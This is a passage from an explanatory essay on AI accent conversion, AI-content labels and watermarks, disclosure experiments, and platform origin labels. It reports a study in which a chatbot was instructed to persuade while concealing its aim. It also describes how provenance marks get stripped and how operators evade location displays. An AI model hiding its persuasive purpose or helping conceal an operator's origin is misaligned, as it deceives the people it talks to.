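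On this view, removing the accent removes a penalty the speaker never deserved. It also removes a penalty that may fall outside Fricker's definition. If a listener doubts a Polish speaker only because her speech takes effort to follow, he is making a mistake, but not necessarily a prejudiced one. Conversion helps her in both cases if it works. How much it helps depends on the setting, since accents barely affect belief in trivia but clearly hurt people's chances of being hired. Zhang says he got the idea for Sanas from a friend in a call centre, whose pay suffered because customers complained about his accent.

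### Who has to change

Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice their prejudice and correct for it, whereas accent software changes how the speaker sounds and leaves the listener unchanged. The linguists Babel and Cardoso compare it to glasses that make everyone's skin look the same colour. They also ask why, if the aim is comprehension, nobody seems to be applying it to agents with Québécois or Newfoundland accents. Zhou Koval objects that the software reinforces the idea of a neutral accent, when everybody has an accent.

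I find the comparison with the glasses persuasive as a criticism of employers but less so as a criticism of Kumar, who was already using heavy metal to try to get rid of his accent, unpaid. Agents in India and the Philippines have long taken accent training and adopted American names, as the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate notes in a project that is otherwise critical of Sanas. For these workers, the software may replace a burden instead of adding one. It would be better if customers stopped being rude about accents, but people who answer their calls eight hours a day have to deal with that rudeness now.

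It matters a great deal whether workers can refuse accent conversion. Zhou Koval thinks agents should decide for themselves, because some regard their accent as part of their heritage and it makes others anxious. Zhang says he also favours choice, but that some clients prefer to install the software for everyone. *Plural Voices* surveyed 313 outsourcing workers in the Philippines in March 2026. Pressure to sound neutral was concentrated among voice workers, and few workers knew how to challenge AI tools' judgements of their language. The survey was not representative, so it can't show how common such pressure is.

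The loss of exposure to accents is a harder objection to answer, because it affects people who never agreed to the masking. Babel and Cardoso argue that an accent becomes easier to understand with experience, and that hearing varied accents makes people better listeners generally. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023) found that as people heard more of a non-native accent, they listened with less effort and thought better of the speaker. That doesn't establish that they would think better of other foreign speakers, and the two British experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice makes Polish-accented speakers more believable. Still, if exposure does reduce bias, each company that masks accents gets smoother calls but harms immigrants whom its customers will meet elsewhere.

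Some tools help non-native speakers without disguising where they come from. *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026) tested one on 25 pairs, each made up of a native and a non-native speaker working on tasks together. The tool offered the non-native speaker translations as she talked and gave both partners a way to understand each other's difficulties. Non-native speakers felt more confident and less anxious with it, especially those with a below-average command of the language. Their partners still heard their accents. Call centres would probably find this kind of tool less attractive, because customers in a hurry have little reason to cooperate.

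### Agents and exiles

The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 were probably serving the Russian government, and had asked ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. A Russian who has fled to Tbilisi and criticises the war under a false name, because her parents still live in Perm, might make the same request to hide from that government.

Some engineers design for people like her. *PHONOS* (2026), a system that converts Indian-accented English into General American as the person talks, treats an accent as private information. It aims to reduce the cues that could let a listener or a program infer someone's first language, region or social background, and a covert agent would want to reduce the same cues.

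Any rule that restored the cues to where a speaker comes from would affect honest speakers as well as covert agents. Suppose a government required accent software to play an announcement when in use, and 1,000 people used the software, ten of them covert agents. If half the agents avoided the rule by running their own software, the announcement would play for 990 honest people and five agents. A listener who became suspicious each time she heard it would be wrong 99.5% of the time.

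A reader who commented on the Global News story regretted losing a "small" safeguard against fraud, which was to hang up on any caller with an accent who claimed to be from the bank, and then ring the bank. Ringing the bank is good advice whatever the caller sounds like, but people who do it only when they hear an accent will hang up on honest employees and trust fraudsters who sound local.

Showing which country the exile runs her account from could help the people looking for her. A rule that made software preserve her accent could also help them, if someone from Perm recognised it. Lawmakers could exempt people at risk, but she would have to tell somebody who she is to claim the exemption.

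## Labels that say content was made with AI

The European Union, China and California have told companies to mark content as made with AI, rather than trying to restore the cues that AI removes. These labels help viewers judge whether a presenter is a real person, but they are less useful for working out who is behind the video, because exiles, call-centre agents and covert operators all use the same tools.

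A platform may base an AI label on a signed record attached to the file, a hidden pattern in the picture or sound, software that guesses from appearance, or the uploader's own disclosure. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that look for marks the AI tool left in the file.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies. Suppose a designer at a foreign ministry asks an image generator for a cartoon of a rival country's president sinking in a paper boat, then crops it. If her tools follow the standard, they build a record in four steps.

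The software first runs the file through a *hash function*, a formula that turns any file into a number of fixed length. Changing a single pixel gives a different number. The software then lists what happened to the file, such as the colour adjustment and crop in a sample record on imgkey, an explainer site. It signs the number and the list together with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the private key. Finally, the software adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular company.

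| Part of the record | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the record describes | Whether the picture shows anything true |
| List of edits | The signing software reported these steps | What happened before that software opened the file |
| Signature | Nobody has altered the record since the key's holder signed it | Who holds the key |
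| Certificate | An authority linked the key to a named company | Who was using the company's software |

The certificate usually names the company that made the tool. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, the vendor of the software or hardware issues the signature. People or organisations that want their own name on a file can add a separate statement proving that they control a particular digital identity. The ministry could do this, but it has little reason to when it posts under its own name, and people running a covert campaign would want to avoid identifying themselves.

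The cartoon can therefore carry a valid record showing that an AI tool made it and somebody cropped it, while the viewer learns nothing about the ministry. An immigrant who used the same tool to draw a birthday card would get the same record. Genuine photographs have this gap too. If a ministry employee photographs one carefully chosen ruin with a C2PA camera, the record will correctly show that the picture is real.

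### How the record gets lost

Because a hash identifies an exact file, harmless changes break the match just as dishonest ones do. When a platform compresses a video to save space, it creates a new file with a new hash. The old record no longer matches, so the platform has to sign a new one for the video to have a valid record. A screenshot is also a new file, and it starts with no record. A picture without a record may therefore be a deepfake or a holiday photo that someone forwarded.

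A *watermark* is harder to lose because the generator hides it in the content itself, for example as tiny pixel changes across the whole image. Software that knows the pattern can often still find it after compression. imgkey recommends using both methods because a watermark or a visual fingerprint survives moderate changes and can lead a checker back to a stored copy of the record.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks AI companies for both signed records and watermarks, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough for most content that circulates online. Plain text can't carry a signed record, however, and the code accepts that watermarks may be less reliable in longer passages. It doesn't require them at all in text shorter than 200 *tokens* (the word fragments that language models produce), or roughly 150 words. Most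 comments under a Facebook post are below that limit, probably including many that the Burke Institute's Russian promoters wrote with ChatGPT.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether the marks that identify AI-made content survive posting on social media. They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded the posts again where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for. This fits the idea that watermarks last longer than attached records.

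A watermark usually identifies only the generator, and only if the generator's maker chose to add one. An operator who runs a downloaded model, as Russia's Storm-1516 apparently did, can skip the watermark.

### Software that guesses and uploaders who tell

Detectors are programs trained on real and generated examples to tell the two apart, and they don't need cooperation from the person who made the file. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a ready-made image detector on 400 pictures. The detector caught 73% of the fully generated images and wrongly flagged 3% of the real images tested with them. It caught 35% of the photographs that AI had only partly edited and wrongly flagged 6% of the originals.

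Overall, the detector caught 54% of the images that involved AI and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real photographs. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 images, 100 of which involve AI, it would flag 54 of those 100 and miss the other 46. It would also flag about 40 real photographs, so more than four in ten of its flags would be wrong. A stronger detector would make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

All four platforms in the audit let uploaders say that they used AI, and all but X require it. These labels miss covert campaigns, because the people running them won't tick the box. Honest uploaders also make mistakes. LeeYouk asked 15 creators to post three war images each and record how AI had changed them. One selected "audio cleanup" for all three, although the posts had no sound. Nine attached a source picture for an image that came without an original.

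### What platforms label

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked which of their uploads had an automatic AI label after 24 hours. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, a total of 36 of 59 (61%). Fifteen of the 17 files carried detectable machine-readable marks. YouTube, which Google owns, did not label the OpenAI video, although the researchers list Google's watermark among the marks in OpenAI's output. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to tap to find them.

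Labeling was worse on real posts. The researchers collected 10,722 posts using search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with some about AI, and examined 500 by hand. The platform had labeled only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on sensitive subjects, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The three people who classified the posts could not always be sure what was AI. They counted a post as a deepfake if it might fool someone with little digital experience, and a looser or stricter test would give a different percentage.

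Platforms are still improving. An audit by the publication Indicator earlier in 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that YouTube labelled about half of Indicator's test uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two audits used different AI tools, so progress probably explains only part of the difference. Outsiders have to run such tests because the public database of moderation decisions that platforms report to the EU offers no way to pick out AI labels.

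### Whether an AI label weakens a message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on political text. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much their support changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

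The experiment was large enough to make this fairly convincing. Gallegos and colleagues estimated that people who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. The experiment would have detected a label that removed half of the message's influence, but might have missed one that removed a tenth. The researchers also chose policies on which few people held firm views, so that a label would have plenty of persuasion to reduce.

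The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which readers can weigh without trusting the author. They expect labels to weaken messages more when the messages sound more human. An AI-generated soldier complaining about his officers, like those on Ukrainian social media, depends on viewers believing that he has been at the front. Learning that he doesn't exist should matter more than learning that software wrote an argument about college sports.

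*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card labelling the chatbot as AI before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

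| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot (between 98% and 99% of people in every group). Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their result doesn't cover labels in social media feeds. Someone scrolling past a realistic presenter may not know that she is synthetic.

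### Telling people the purpose

Learning the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its influence, and the estimated influence fell on all 60 policies. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign and wanted harsher penalties for it.

A listener might hope to learn from a foreign accent whether the speaker has an interest in what the listener comes to believe, but an accent is a poor guide to this. A country's name seems to be a poor guide too, since Americans who thought a chatbot was Chinese changed their views about as much as those who thought it was American. A label that states which position the chatbot was instructed to defend leaves people much less to work out.

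The notice gave several pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the effect may come from learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which would annoy people whatever the aim was. A campaign that announced its purpose would have no such instruction to reveal and might lose less of its influence. The effect could also fade as people get used to these notices. But participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas people outside the experiment could read the notice and leave, which would make it more protective than the results suggest.

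A notice that content was made with AI would make almost any persuader less persuasive, including a health ministry that wants people to get vaccinated. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept this drawback. They also point out that the notice is only as reliable as the campaign that writes it, so they want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

### Labels on pictures and video

LeeYouk, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026) found that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made ones. An operator who attaches a false claim to a real photograph from another war therefore benefits when other people's AI-generated images are labeled.

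A labelled video can also still have some influence on viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. Viewers who had read beforehand that the video was fake still tended to be influenced by the confession when judging that person's guilt, even when they believed the warning.

A label's wording also affects how people respond. Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk also reviews, compared labels that describe how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label did little to reduce people's desire to share or like them. Other studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engaged less with labelled posts. If those studies are right, an AI label might work partly the way an origin cue seems to, by putting viewers off before they watch. It would then also put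 them off a dubbed lecture by an honest foreign speaker.

LeeYouk's small study suggests that viewers can distinguish an honest disclosure from a truthful image. Fifteen Americans looked at nine posts about the war between the United States and Iran. Three had fully AI-generated images, three had photographs partly edited with AI, and three had unaltered originals. Viewers could open a history showing which techniques the creator had used and why. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the image, and ten of the 15 viewers gave such a rating at least once. For a generated picture of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5 and trust in the image averaged 1.73.

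One viewer wrote, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less," and said this held even when the publisher disclosed it. But a photograph of graves that its creator said had been enhanced with AI scored 3.47 for trust. There were few viewers and each picture showed a different subject, so the scores are only suggestive. They fit the idea that people use details about what AI changed, which a plain label leaves out.

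### What a missing label is worth

Given the audit figures, a missing label is only weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 realistic clips are deepfakes, and that the platform labels 33 of them and never labels a real clip by mistake. That leaves 967 unlabelled clips, and a viewer who assumed they were all real would be wrong about 67 of them. A viewer who started out thinking that 10% of clips were fake should lower that estimate only to about 7% for an unlabelled clip.

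If the platform labelled 90 of the 100 deepfakes, only about 1% of unlabelled clips would be fake. Viewers could then reasonably be less wary, but the ten remaining fakes would come disproportionately from people who know how to remove marks, so better labelling would help the most determined deceivers pass off their clips as real. Labelling is still worthwhile if the other 90 would have misled people, but less so if most of them were adverts and cat videos, as in Atencia-Linares and Artiga's defence of trusting video.

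### The law in December 2026

The table below summarises the three sets of rules. A *provider* is the company that offers an AI tool.

| | Who must add hidden marks | Who must add visible labels | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of tools that generate text, images, sound or video | Anyone who publishes deepfakes professionally, or AI-written text on public matters without editorial review | 2 August 2026, except that older tools had until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks |
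| China | Providers | Providers, and platforms that find signs of AI in a post | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Providers of image, video and audio tools with over a million monthly users | Nobody, but providers must offer users a visible label | 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's labelling rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed other parts of the act but gave only older tools extra time to comply with Article 50, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The code of practice requiring signed records and watermarks is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says no other technology meets the code's requirements for signed records.

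By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Synthesia, whose avatars read the news for Wolf News. Elon Musk's xAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were not on the list. Adobe, a founder of C2PA, was not on it either, so a company's absence is poor evidence that it doesn't mark its output.

China puts more of the work on platforms. They must check files for hidden marks and add a visible notice if they find any. If they find other traces of AI, they must label the post as suspected AI content. From January, California will require large platforms to let users see a file's provenance data and forbid them from knowingly stripping it, which the audit found platforms commonly do. The EU's AI Act places no such duty on platforms that only distribute other people's content. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent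 marking of deepfakes as one step the largest platforms could take to reduce risks to society.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a realistic avatar counts as a deepfake even if it depicts nobody in particular, so the synthetic Polish women who argued for leaving the EU would have needed a label. An AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event is not a deepfake. By the same reasoning, Iran's toy figures would probably need no visible label, although the company whose tool generated them would have to add a hidden mark.

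Honest speakers may have to add a label that the cartoonists don't need. Under the guidelines, a radio broadcast needs no label for technical adjustments that leave the speakers' words and way of speaking unchanged. Accent conversion changes the way a person speaks, so a foreign journalist who uses it on air might have to label her voice.

Foreign operators have to follow the EU's labelling rules if they expect people in the EU to see what they post, and fines run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a contractor in Moscow would be difficult. Operators could also use exceptions in the rules. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt, and covert operators already pose as private citizens. AI-written articles on public matters need no label if a human has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility, so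 a front organisation could name an editor. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, welcomes the rules but doubts that they are enough on their own to deal with threats such as foreign interference.

Two European measures come closer to the notice that halved the chatbot's influence. A 2024 regulation requires political advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsors but, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, it does not cover chatbots. The Commission's non-binding guidelines tell makers of AI agents to design them to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent designed this way would tell people which campaign or government it was acting for, provided that whoever set it up had entered the true name.

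## Showing, or looking up, where an account is run from

An *origin label* is a notice of who controls an account or outlet, or which country it is run from. In 2018 YouTube began putting a notice of government funding under videos from state broadcasters, and Facebook and Twitter added similar labels in 2020. In November 2025 X (formerly Twitter) began showing a country or region for ordinary accounts. A reader who learns that the Russian government funds a channel can guess whose interests it serves, but learning that an account is in Nigeria shows only where somebody was using the app.

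### Labels on state media

YouTube's early labels did little because viewers overlooked them. Nassetta and Gross tested them with clips from RT in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*. In April 2020 the notice "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government" appeared in a pale grey box below the video, and viewers who got it were no more likely to know about the funding than viewers who didn't. YouTube then made the box blue. In a second experiment in July, with 1,275 Americans, 51% of those who got the notice knew about the funding, up from 36% in April. The colour may not explain the whole increase, since the second experiment used a different clip and different people. Showing the same words on the screen for ten seconds before and after the clip raised the figure to 64%.

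The July clip accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference and lowered viewers' trust in outlets like CNN and NBC by 5%. The blue notice offset part of that loss. When the words appeared on the screen itself, viewers trusted those outlets about as much as people who had watched a video on birdwatching.

Anyone who looks up RT can see that it is Russian. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, instead tested alerts on accounts that hide a foreign government's role. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, they showed 1,483 Americans a meme based on real disinformation. Democrats saw a claim that Republicans were suppressing votes, and Republicans saw a claim that Democrats were committing voter fraud. For some participants, a conspicuous warning beside the post identified the account as belonging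 to the Russian government or to an unnamed foreign government.

Among people who preferred Twitter, the alerts made Democrats 23% to 26% less likely to call the claim true, and Republicans 8% to 17% less likely. Both groups also became less willing to like or retweet it. Among people who preferred Facebook, only Democrats who saw the Russian alert believed the claim less, and the alerts didn't reduce anyone's willingness to like or share it. Everyone saw the post in the style of the site they preferred, so the results may differ because the users differ, not because the sites do. A platform can only post such an alert if it knows who runs the account, but Arnold and colleagues accept that platforms will rarely be certain, and suggest wording that gives a probability.

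The label people saw on Twitter was much fainter, a line of small grey text under the account's name. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) tested it in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*. In May 2022, they showed 16 tweets to each of 2,555 Americans. Six of the tweets came from the Chinese outlet *Global Times*, which few participants had heard of. Some participants saw those six tagged as Chinese state-affiliated media, some as Serbian, some as state-affiliated with no country, and some with no tag. Another group saw a blue fact-check label under the false tweets.

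Without tags, people rated the outlet's false claims 1.92 on average on a four-point accuracy scale. With the Chinese, Serbian and general tags, the averages were 1.99, 1.98 and 1.92. The tags had no measurable effect on these ratings, and they didn't reduce trust in *Global Times* either. The fact-check label lowered the average to 1.73, so people's ratings could change.

Most people seem not to have noticed the tags. Only 15% to 31% of those shown them remembered them correctly, although 84% of participants could recognize a tweet they had read. A survey error left one tweet untagged in the Chinese version, which may have lowered the 15% figure. Those who did notice the tags may have misunderstood them. A third of participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media, and among them the Chinese and Serbian tags made false tweets seem slightly more accurate. Someone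 who thinks of a public broadcaster may take "state-affiliated" as a sign of reliability.

| Label | Share of viewers who noticed or remembered it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube notice below the video, July 2020 | 51% | Offset part of RT's effect on trust in the media |
| The same words on the screen | 71% | Offset all of it |
| Twitter's grey state-media tags | 15% to 31% | None on belief |
| Twitter-style fact-check label | 52% | Reduced belief in false claims |

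In a 2023 study that Betzer and colleagues review, Patricia Moravec and colleagues found that Facebook's labels reduced engagement with state media posts only when people noticed the labels, and had a larger effect when the country was disliked. But people who are already wary may look for labels, which would make the labels seem more effective than they are.

Tags might also reduce sharing without changing belief. Sharing of Chinese state media on Twitter seems to have fallen after the platform added the tags, and engagement with state media seems to have risen after it removed them in April 2023. But Twitter had also stopped recommending the tagged outlets, so people may have shared fewer posts because they saw fewer.

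### What X began to show

X's "About this account" panel shows the country or region where an account is based, when it joined, how often it has changed its username, and sometimes which country's app store it used. X works out the location from the account's IP addresses, which identify internet connections and roughly where they are. According to Social Media Today, users can show a region instead of a country but can't turn the display off, and X doesn't show locations for official government accounts.

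In its first weekend, X's location feature listed some popular accounts that appeared American as based abroad. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that @MAGANationX, a self-described "Patriot Voice for We The People", was in Eastern Europe, and @American was in Pakistan. Axios (2025) described several accounts that were presented as belonging to Trump-supporting women but were based in Thailand. In Europe, Euronews (2025) reported accusations that dozens of pro-Russian and anti-EU accounts had misled their readers.

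Not all of these accounts had lied. A fan page for Ivanka Trump with nearly a million followers was run from Nigeria, but a Nigerian can be a fan. The most likely motive was money, since X pays popular accounts a share of advertising revenue. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public that posing as an American pays better than being an Indian or Russian influencer. *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos*, by the researcher Renée DiResta, compares these operators with the teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, who made money from fake news sites in 2016. The teenagers also tried stories about Democrats, but pro-Trump stories brought the most clicks. Fortune (2025) found no evidence tying the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

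The panel was more useful to people who already had suspicions. Linvill and his colleagues had long thought that Iran's government ran certain accounts that supposedly belonged to Britons and argued for Scottish independence. When he looked one up, X showed that the account had connected through an Iranian Android app.

### Errors and forgeries

Some locations were wrong. The panel listed the American author Hank Green in Japan, and three NBC journalists in places they had recently visited. X blamed some errors on an old database and on VPNs, and it warns on some accounts that the location may be inaccurate. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, promised that after an update the accuracy would be "nearly 99.99%".

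The difference between 99% and 99.99% accuracy matters a great deal when few accounts are impostors. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 accounts claiming to be American are really run from abroad, and that X gives the wrong country for 1% of the honest ones. The panel would expose the ten impostors but also mislabel about ten real Americans as foreign. At 99.99% accuracy, it would mislabel about one American for every 100 impostors it exposed.

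A mistake about where an account is run from can harm some people more than others. The Israeli government called one account in Gaza fake after X showed that it had connected through the British app store. The man who runs it posted a video of himself in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to take a master's degree in London. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Michigan Public he worried that the location data would become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with".

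People also forged screenshots that made accounts look as if they had been created overseas, according to the misinformation tracker NewsGuard (CBS News, 2025). Anyone can catch this forgery by opening the real profile, but a reader who trusts the screenshot has no reason to check.

### How impostors and their audiences responded

The best evidence on X's display comes from Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*. They drew on 2.9 million accounts from datasets collected before November 2025, so nobody could avoid inclusion by editing a profile after the display appeared. They used language models to identify 261,250 accounts whose profiles claimed an American location and mentioned American politics. X's panel contradicted the claimed location of 4,100 of these. Chuai and colleagues compared these "mismatched"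 accounts with 4,100 randomly chosen "matched" ones, whose claims agreed with the panel. They collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies, from seven weeks before the display to fourteen weeks after.

Comparing the mismatched accounts before and after would have mixed the display's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that winter. The researchers therefore used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another that faced the same circumstances except for the event of interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups posted 100 times a week before the display. Afterwards the matched accounts posted 90 times a week, perhaps because there was less political news, and the mismatched accounts posted 78 times. The matched accounts' decline suggests that the mismatched accounts would have fallen to 90 even without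 the display. The method therefore attributes the further drop from 90 to 78, or 13%, to the display.

This reasoning works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the weeks before the display. Afterwards, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than expected. The gap widened for about four weeks and then held steady.

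The fall in posting was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear fall for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues think innocent mismatches, such as an American who moved to Berlin and never updated her profile, are more common in Europe. People like her have no reason to post less when X shows their location, so the regional pattern suggests that the accounts that posted less were mostly run by people pretending to be somewhere else.

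Audiences hardly reacted. The average post from a mismatched account drew 1.2% fewer replies and reposts than expected, with a margin of error from a 7% fall to a 5% rise. Total engagement with these accounts fell by 14.2%, but only because they posted less. More people replied to point out the false location than before, but such replies remained rare.

The likely reason is that readers have to open a profile and tap the date the account joined to see its country, and people often reply to a post or share it without visiting the profile. This explanation is tentative because Chuai and colleagues couldn't see who had looked up the country. Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* quotes Bier as saying that people had used the panel over 360 million times soon after launch. X's figure doesn't contradict the explanation, since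 people may have been looking up a few notorious accounts out of curiosity rather than checking authors before reposting.

### Scammers and spies

Before the display was introduced, mismatched accounts posted more misleading material than matched ones, and considerably more about scams and cryptocurrency. They were less abusive and had no distinctive political leaning. After the display was introduced, the fall was steeper among accounts that had posted a lot about cryptocurrency (25.7%, compared with 13% for other accounts) and among those that had posted a lot of right-wing content (21.2%, compared with 12.2%). Chuai and colleagues conclude that the accounts look at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence, and that the two probably overlap, with political posts attracting the audience for the scam.

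I would be careful about extending this to state propaganda, because the study can only count impostors when X shows a different country from the one they claim. A skilled operator posing as an American can use a *residential proxy*, which sends traffic through an ordinary home connection. If that home is in Ohio, X will show the United States, and the study would have counted the account as matched. The mismatched group therefore probably underrepresents professional operators.

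Some of the fall may also come from X suspending accounts. By the time the researchers checked, it had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the matched ones. They don't know when the suspensions happened, but they argue that the numbers are too small to explain the result. They also warn that a 13.1% fall in these accounts doesn't mean a 13.1% fall in deception on X, since operators can go elsewhere. An operator could also open a new account that claims no location.

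State campaigns continued on X after it began showing where accounts are run from. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that the pro-Chinese network that shared the Wolf News videos was active before the November 2026 midterm elections. In October 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026).

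### Location tags beside every comment

On 28 April 2022 Sina Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, abruptly began showing the writer's province, or country for those abroad, on every post and comment. Officials said such tags would curb misinformation and foreign interference.

*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) draws on comments under 165 government and media accounts. The researchers were already saving these every five minutes before the change, so they captured many comments before censors deleted them. The paper compares the days just before the change with the days just after. People abroad kept commenting, and their comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post before returning to normal.

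Chinese users withdrew from commenting on other provinces' affairs. Their comments on posts about local issues fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, and critical comments fell especially sharply. Local users also commented less at first but soon came back. Yang and Xu argue that fear of the authorities can't explain the difference, because people have most to fear from officials in their own province.

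Abuse from other users is a better explanation. Replies that insulted people for their region rose sharply, nearly all of them between users in different provinces. In one exchange, a user tagged as being in Fujian commented on the north-east's shrinking population and brought up its "mafia". Others replied with remarks about fraud in Fujian. Without the tag, they would have seen only a rude comment from a stranger, with no province to insult in return.

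Other Chinese studies report better or more mixed results. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments on three platforms in which location tags reduced cyberbullying, apparently because people cared more about the impression they made. The University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism* summarises research on more than 160,000 Weibo comments, in which criticism fell under government accounts but rose in reposts and under other accounts. Weibo's censorship and China's regional rivalries make the Chinese experience a poor guide to what would happen in Britain or the United States, but it is the closest thing to a trial of moving X's country display next to the post. Most of the harm fell on people the policy wasn't aimed at.

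Even X's less visible version could expose journalists and activists who have fled their countries, as Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns. Showing a region instead of a country helps, but it still narrows the search, and a user who hides her location with a VPN may get a warning on her profile that makes her look suspicious. Readers can also use the display to shut out whole countries. X offers no country filter, but TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026) explains how to automatically hide all accounts from a given country. A reader who hides accounts from Nigeria to avoid fake patriots will also miss what people there post about their own country.

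### Leaving the page

Readers can also investigate a source themselves through *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to search for what others say about whoever is behind it. The term comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who in 2019 published a study of ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judging unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where official-looking names and logos often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and reached better conclusions in much less time.

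People can learn the habit of looking up a source. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues reported a trial in the high schools of one American school district, where 271 students had six 50-minute lessons on it and 228 had their usual classes. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. But the lessons took five hours per student, and students were told to evaluate sources in the tests, whereas people scrolling a feed are not.

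A simpler approach is to remind people to check. Folco Panizza and colleagues ran two online experiments with 5,387 people in 2022, in which a pop-up recommended lateral reading for judging scientific claims. The pop-up led more people to look things up, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct answers helped more generally, which suggests that part of the problem is that people don't much care if they're wrong about a stranger's post.

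Searching can backfire when people look up the story instead of the source. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned unreliable sites. Storm-1516, the Russian operation that uses fake news sites, is well placed to exploit this because it spreads each invented story across many places, so a search may turn up copies.

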